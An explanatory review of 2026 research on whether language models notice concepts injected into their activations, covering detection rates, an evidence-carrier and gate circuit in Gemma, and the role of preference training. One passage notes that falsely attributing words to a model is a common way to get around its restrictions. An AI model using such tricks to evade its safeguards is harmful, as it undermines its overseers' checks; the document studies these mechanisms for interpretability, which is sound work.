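Lindsey changed a model's internal state directly. To find the pattern for a concept such as "bread", he recorded the model's activity when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activity, added the pattern to one layer, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, said it noticed something before it mentioned the concept, and named the concept correctly.

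Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two Anthropic models from 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's production models claimed to notice one. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%.

Adding a pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" anyway, so naming the injected concept is weaker evidence of self-monitoring than saying "yes" when asked whether it detects an injection. But the "yes" would be weak evidence too if the injection simply made the model more agreeable. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. In a smaller Mistral model, however, Victor Godet found that injections did push the model towards "yes" on questions such as whether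 1 + 1 = 3.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided the problem by removing the yes-or-no question. They listed ten words or other tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model to say which. A general tendency to agree would not help a model pick the right position. Three open models with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters picked it 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. With random patterns of the same size, accuracy was below chance, so the models were not just sensitive to the size of the disturbance.

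These figures are somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that the models located best in earlier trials. False alarms also varied greatly with the labels. When the digits were shuffled, the 8-billion-parameter Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the runs without an injection.

Lindsey also found a case where monitoring might be useful to a model. He put an unrelated word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say the word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he injected the word's pattern before the word appeared, the model more often called it intentional. Injecting the pattern afterwards did not have this effect, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activity and not only on the text.

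This test worked best with injections slightly over halfway through the network, while the test for injected thoughts worked best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is several circuits, each of which supports one narrow ability and may reuse mechanisms that serve other purposes. His experiments give no evidence of a general monitor that could answer arbitrary questions about the model's state.

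### What exactly the models detect

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may detect anything unusual rather than injections specifically. They added trials with no injection, but with a prompt saying that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's result with few false alarms on ordinary prompts, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still could not distinguish manipulated prompts from injections.

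This result weakens the claim that models recognise tampering, but a detector of unusual activity still detects something about the network's internal state, whatever caused it. Singh and colleagues set a higher standard, which requires a system to represent that state as its own. They point out that a simple program could accurately print "my activations were altered" whenever total activity passed a threshold. The program would monitor the internal state in the broad sense, because it responds to that state, but it would not meet their standard.

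In other experiments, models did not report changes to their internal activity at all. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activity of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked whether anything had changed. Altered trials received higher scores than unaltered ones in 50.07% of comparisons, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. Yet a simple classifier that read the same activity detected the change with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. After being trained to report such changes, a model classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials correctly.

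Model size cannot explain why Ferrara's result differs from that of Zou and colleagues, whose three models all fall within the size range he tested. The choice of concepts and the form of the question are more likely reasons. Prompts can greatly affect results. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% when given accurate information about how introspection might work. But a similar document lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%.

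A state can affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injecting a pattern associated with pain changed what a model did, and a classifier could still detect the pattern at the point where the model formed its answer. But the model reported it no more often than matched controls, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model could name the state without error.

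*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, distinguishes between a small set of internal representations that a model can put into words and the rest of its processing. If this is right, whether a model reports an injected state should depend on whether the injection reaches that set, which might explain some of the conflicting results. A classifier's success would also be poor evidence of monitoring, because the classifier can use information that the model does not use for reporting.

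### How an injection changes the answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the process inside Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They used transcoders, separately trained approximations that break a layer's calculation into many simpler features. When they injected concepts at layer 37, the model reported about 39% of them, and it gave no false alarms. The process has four steps:

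1. The injected pattern pushes the model's activity in a direction that does not fit the conversation.
2. In the next few layers, features called evidence carriers become active. Each responds more strongly the further the activity moves in its own preferred direction. Some relate to the concept, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others normally respond to interjections and informal changes of subject.
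3. The carriers suppress gate features in layers 45 to 61. These gates are most active when there is no injection, and they favour the answer "No".
4. With the gates suppressed, the default "No" weakens and the model can report an injection.

The two kinds of feature are necessary because a gate has to respond to movement in either direction. Let x be the strength of an injection along one direction, positive or negative. A single ReLU feature that reads x can only keep rising or keep falling as x increases, apart from a flat stretch at zero. But two carriers can compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and a gate that subtracts both from a starting value of 2 then computes

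max(0, 2 − |x|).

The gate is 2 without an injection and falls to zero when x is 2 or −2. The main gate in Gemma had a similar shape, highest at zero and lower on both sides.

Macar and colleagues tested the steps by changing the features. When they reset the top gates to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary runs made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Disabling the carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity.

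It is harder to say whether these parts form a module. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and disabling the most influential ones reduced detection only modestly. The 200 gates studied are more concentrated, but many of them are also active around negative answers in ordinary text, so disabling them would probably affect other tasks. When the model had to name the concept whether or not it had noticed anything, resetting the gates reduced its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so detecting and naming rely on partly different mechanisms. The evidence points to a distributed process with a fairly specialised last stage rather than a single part that could be removed cleanly.

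This circuit also resembles the threshold program that Singh and colleagues describe, although it combines evidence from many directions and takes account of context. It shows that the reports have an internal cause, but does not establish whether any feature represents the model's own state as unusual.

In the task with ten positions, Zou and colleagues identified a different set of parts. Thirty-two attention heads in the middle layers affected whether a model reported an injection, and one or two later heads affected which position it named. They then combined the middle heads' activity from a run with one injected position with the later heads' activity from a run with another. The models named the position from the later heads' run 38% to 40% of the time and the position from the middle heads' run only 3% to 5% of the time.

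Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that disabling whole attention layers hardly affected detection. The difference may come from the tasks, because Zou and colleagues injected the concept at an earlier token, and only attention can carry information from one token to another. Zou and colleagues also did not study the parts of each layer that process each token separately, where Macar and colleagues found the gates. If different tests rely on different parts of the model, that supports Lindsey's idea of several narrow circuits.

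### The training stage that produces the ability

A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually then train it on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They may later train it on pairs of answers to favour the better one, commonly using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training, and trained some of these copies further on 5,000 pairs of answers. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of trial should score about zero.

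| Training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Released model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 points |
| Released model after DPO | +9.8 |
| Fine-tuned model, then more training on the better answers alone | −13.5 |
| Fine-tuned model, then DPO | +14.4 |
| Fine-tuned model, then DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuned model, then DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |
| DPO without supervised fine-tuning | +8.4 |

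Training on comparisons between better and worse answers seems to matter, because training on the better answers alone did not produce the ability. The domain of the answers mattered much less, since preference data from any one domain produced some ability and no domain was necessary.

Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time when there was one and 42% when there was not. Afterwards, it still detected about 39% of injections of the same strength, but the false alarms had disappeared. This suggests that the model had learned to say "No" by default and to change its answer when its activity was unusual. The main gate's characteristic response was also much weaker before post-training, so post-training probably developed the mechanism and did not just make the model more likely to use it.

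Post-training also seems to hide some of the model's ability to detect injected concepts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activity that leads it to refuse requests, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained one constant pattern and added it to the activity on every trial, which raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms.

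### Efficiency or the demands of post-training

None of these experiments varies weight decay, sparsity or another efficiency penalty while measuring self-monitoring, so they cannot show whether efficiency produces it. The evidence on size is indirect. Macar and colleagues found higher detection rates in Qwen3-235B than in the smaller Gemma 3 27B with several versions of the prompt, but the two models differ in more than size. Lindsey found the best results in Anthropic's most capable models but no strong relationship with capability among the others.

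Even a clear effect of size would be hard to interpret. If models developed monitors because they had few neurons, smaller models should have them more often, but smaller models are also worse at most tasks.

The Gemma circuit might well require few extra resources. Many of its carriers seem to have other uses, so the network may need to add little besides the gates, and the success of a single constant pattern suggests that small changes can have a large effect. But having no monitor would require even fewer resources, so the circuit must help with something. Developers do not normally inject concepts during training, so, as Lindsey points out, any such mechanism must have developed for another purpose.

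One proposal is that post-training makes self-monitoring useful by rewarding consistency and self-prediction. Unlike a text predictor, which has to continue anybody's writing, an assistant has to keep up one character over a long conversation. It would benefit from predicting what it was about to say and from detecting when a user had falsely attributed words to it, which is a common way to get around a model's restrictions. Lindsey's experiment with unrelated words fits this account. So does the finding that Gemma detected injections best in its normal role as the assistant and gave false alarms when the prompt presented the exchange as a story.

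The table of training stages fits less well. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model to play the assistant, but it did not produce the ability. Preference training did, without needing data on any particular subject. Binder and colleagues and Ferrara show that models can learn about themselves when researchers reward them for it directly, but they do not show that ordinary post-training contains such a reward. Perhaps preference training teaches a model more generally when to withhold a likely answer, and the gates are one result. Macar and colleagues did not identify how post-training produces the circuit.

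The accounts are compatible, since post-training could create the need for a monitor and efficiency could determine its form. An experiment could distinguish between them by training copies of one base model on the same number of preference pairs, while varying how often those pairs reward consistency with the model's earlier answers. Each version would be trained with several strengths of weight decay. If detection depended on the content of the pairs and hardly changed with weight decay, that would favour the post-training account.
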